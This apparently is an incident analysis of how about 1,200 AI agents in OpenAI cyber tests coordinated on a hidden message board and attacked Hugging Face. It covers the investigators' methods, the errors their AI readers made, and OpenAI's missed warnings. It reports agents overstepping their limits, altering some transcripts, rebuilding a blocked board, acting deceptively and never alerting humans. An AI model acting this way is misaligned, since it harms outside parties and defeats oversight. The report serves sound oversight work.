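After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. With the broader set, on the third visit, they could follow projects that passed through dozens of agents, and they learned that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Neither report explains the difference.

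### Who wrote a message and who acted on it

Most messages were hard to understand on their own. The first one on the board read, after a two-letter prefix, "HELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". A reader needs the agent's reasoning to learn that it had concluded its task was impossible because no other part of the program used the output of the faulty code.

To recover this context, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol list the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read in each section of every transcript, and summarise what they meant at the time. A message counted as read only if the agent did something in response. Matching the two lists connected messages to their writers and readers, which is the main step in building a linked episode.

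GPT-5.6 Sol also rated, from 1 to 5, how much each message had changed what its reader did. These ratings help to separate influential messages from those that other agents ignored. The method produced about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, far more than the board contained, probably because it counted many that agents had tried and failed to post. The investigators used it to see how the agents' work shifted over time. They warn that the numbers may be imprecise.

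Investigators used this method to trace how far one agent's assignments spread. An agent whose name began with PHASEONE sent roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine belonged to agents whose work could be traced back to it. With so few transcripts, the true share could be between about 15% and 49%, but even 15% would be a lot of influence for one agent among 1,200.

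That agent's name, PHASEONE, came from the program it had to attack, PhaseOneDecompresserFuzzer. The investigators at first thought the name meant the first phase of a large project. Someone who makes this mistake sees a project with stages instead of an agent giving orders. The investigators discovered the error only on the third visit, when they could trace almost any message to its author.

### Putting times on the actions

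The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but none for the actions in between. The investigators looked for moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for instance by asking its computer for the date. They then spaced the steps between two such moments evenly. If an agent saw the time $t_1$ at step $a$ and the time $t_2$ at step $b$, the estimate for a step $k$ between them is

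$$t_k = t_1 + \frac{k-a}{b-a}\,(t_2 - t_1)$$

If an agent saw the time 10:00 at step 40 and 10:10 at step 60, and we assume each step took equally long, we can estimate that step 45 happened at 10:02:30. The estimate will be wrong if a single step, such as waiting for a program to finish, took up most of the ten minutes.

The investigators tested the method about 139,000 times by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered the parts of the transcripts where times were easy to estimate.

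They therefore asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Ten happened at moments when an agent had seen the time, and the investigators' times for these were right to within seconds. The other ten happened between such moments, and the investigators' estimates were right to within a few minutes. That is reassuring, but a sample of ten could easily miss errors that affect a tenth of such estimates.

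This timeline is good enough to show that the attack grew rapidly on July 11, but often not to show which of two agents had an idea first. Three agents seemed to have made one discovery before the agent that spread it, but the investigators couldn't rule out an error in the times.

The investigators also used the timeline for questions they could not answer from any transcript. In one case, an agent warned the others to stop a risky experiment because the volunteers had gone silent. The investigators found that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning, more than in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. This fits the agent's explanation, but the investigators did not have time to confirm that the experiment had caused the agents to stop.

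### What the AI readers got wrong

On the first visit, the investigators had AI readers search only 10 to 30 transcripts for each kind of behaviour. OpenAI later raised the investigators' usage limit tenfold, and they eventually ran 12 searches over the full set. One looked for agents helping each other, and another for agents trying to alert a human. The AI readers listed the relevant passages, and other AI agents studied a selection of these and wrote up their conclusions.

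The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were often hard to understand and didn't highlight the most important findings. Two of the searches most closely related to joint behaviour covered large joint projects and team structures. The investigators didn't have time to use much of the analysis from these two searches, although they studied both subjects in other ways.

Some of the AI agents' mistakes were simple. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, but only three to six were real. Another search missed several examples of the behaviour it was meant to find.

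The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent took a plainly malicious and deceptive step in the attack, but the AI reader's account did not make that clear. The investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, and it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the message board had approved it. A person relying on these two accounts would have thought the behaviour much less serious than the transcript showed.

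GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident, and about 5% of the agents ran on it. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. The other AI reader they mention, GPT-5.6 Terra, belongs to the same family, so it may miss some of the same things.

The investigators think a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say they couldn't have done a similar investigation in six days without AI.

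### Which conclusions depend on the AI readers

| Conclusion | Main evidence | Dependence on AI readers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Matching records at both companies | Low |
| About 1,200 agents used the message board | A text search for the board's address | Low |
| They sent more than 70,000 messages and files | A copy of the board, sorted by fixed rules | Moderate, because AI agents wrote most of the rules |
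| About 700 agents joined the attack | An AI search of all the transcripts | High |
| Most joined to learn about the scoring program | AI labels for 100 agents | High, but other evidence supports it |
| No agent tried to alert a human | An AI search that found no attempts | High |

The figure of 1,200 is more reliable than the figure of 700, though the two often appear together. The 1,200 came from a text search, which anyone with the transcripts could repeat with the same result. The 700 depends on an AI reader's judgement of whether each agent "joined the attack", and another AI reader might classify some agents differently.

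The agents' motives are even harder to reconstruct. AI readers labelled 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and found that 97 showed an interest in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. They judged interest in the scoring program to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and interest in solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, and think the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

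OpenAI instead describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that METR and Redwood Research reject this common view. The best argument for their position, which doesn't depend on the labels, is that the agents had little reason to steal the answers because they had confirmed on the message board that they could already produce them.

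The claim that no agent tried to alert a human is the hardest to check, because there is no passage for a person to read and nobody measured how often this search missed a real case.

### What OpenAI's own teams had noticed

People at OpenAI had seen agents exchanging messages weeks before the attack. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board around May 26. On June 27, a security alert led other staff to ExploitGym, and they worked out that the agents had turned the software service into a message board. The staff on call advised that the test could continue.

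On July 4, heavy use by the agents made the service unavailable. Investigators found that someone had gained administrator access. They rebuilt the service and blocked the weaknesses they had found, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7. But the leaders handling the incident didn't realise that the agents had a message board, or why their communication mattered. By the next day, agents had created a new board.

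As in the hidden-profile experiments, different people held different parts of the evidence. The staff in June knew that agents were communicating, and the staff in July knew that the service had been compromised. Anyone who knew both facts would have had good reason to check whether the agents could still communicate after the repair.

OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until July 20, a week after it ended. On July 17, it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

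OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs could have led to an earlier response. It has since expanded its AI monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI makes this claim in hindsight, now that it knows what to look for. An alert is also not enough on its own, since the people who received the June 27 alert correctly identified the message board but let the test continue.

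OpenAI's new procedures will list unauthorised coordination between agents among the behaviours that staff may have to escalate, and specify who has to be involved. If staff receive one of the most serious alerts and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the agents, even if they don't yet understand what the agents are doing.
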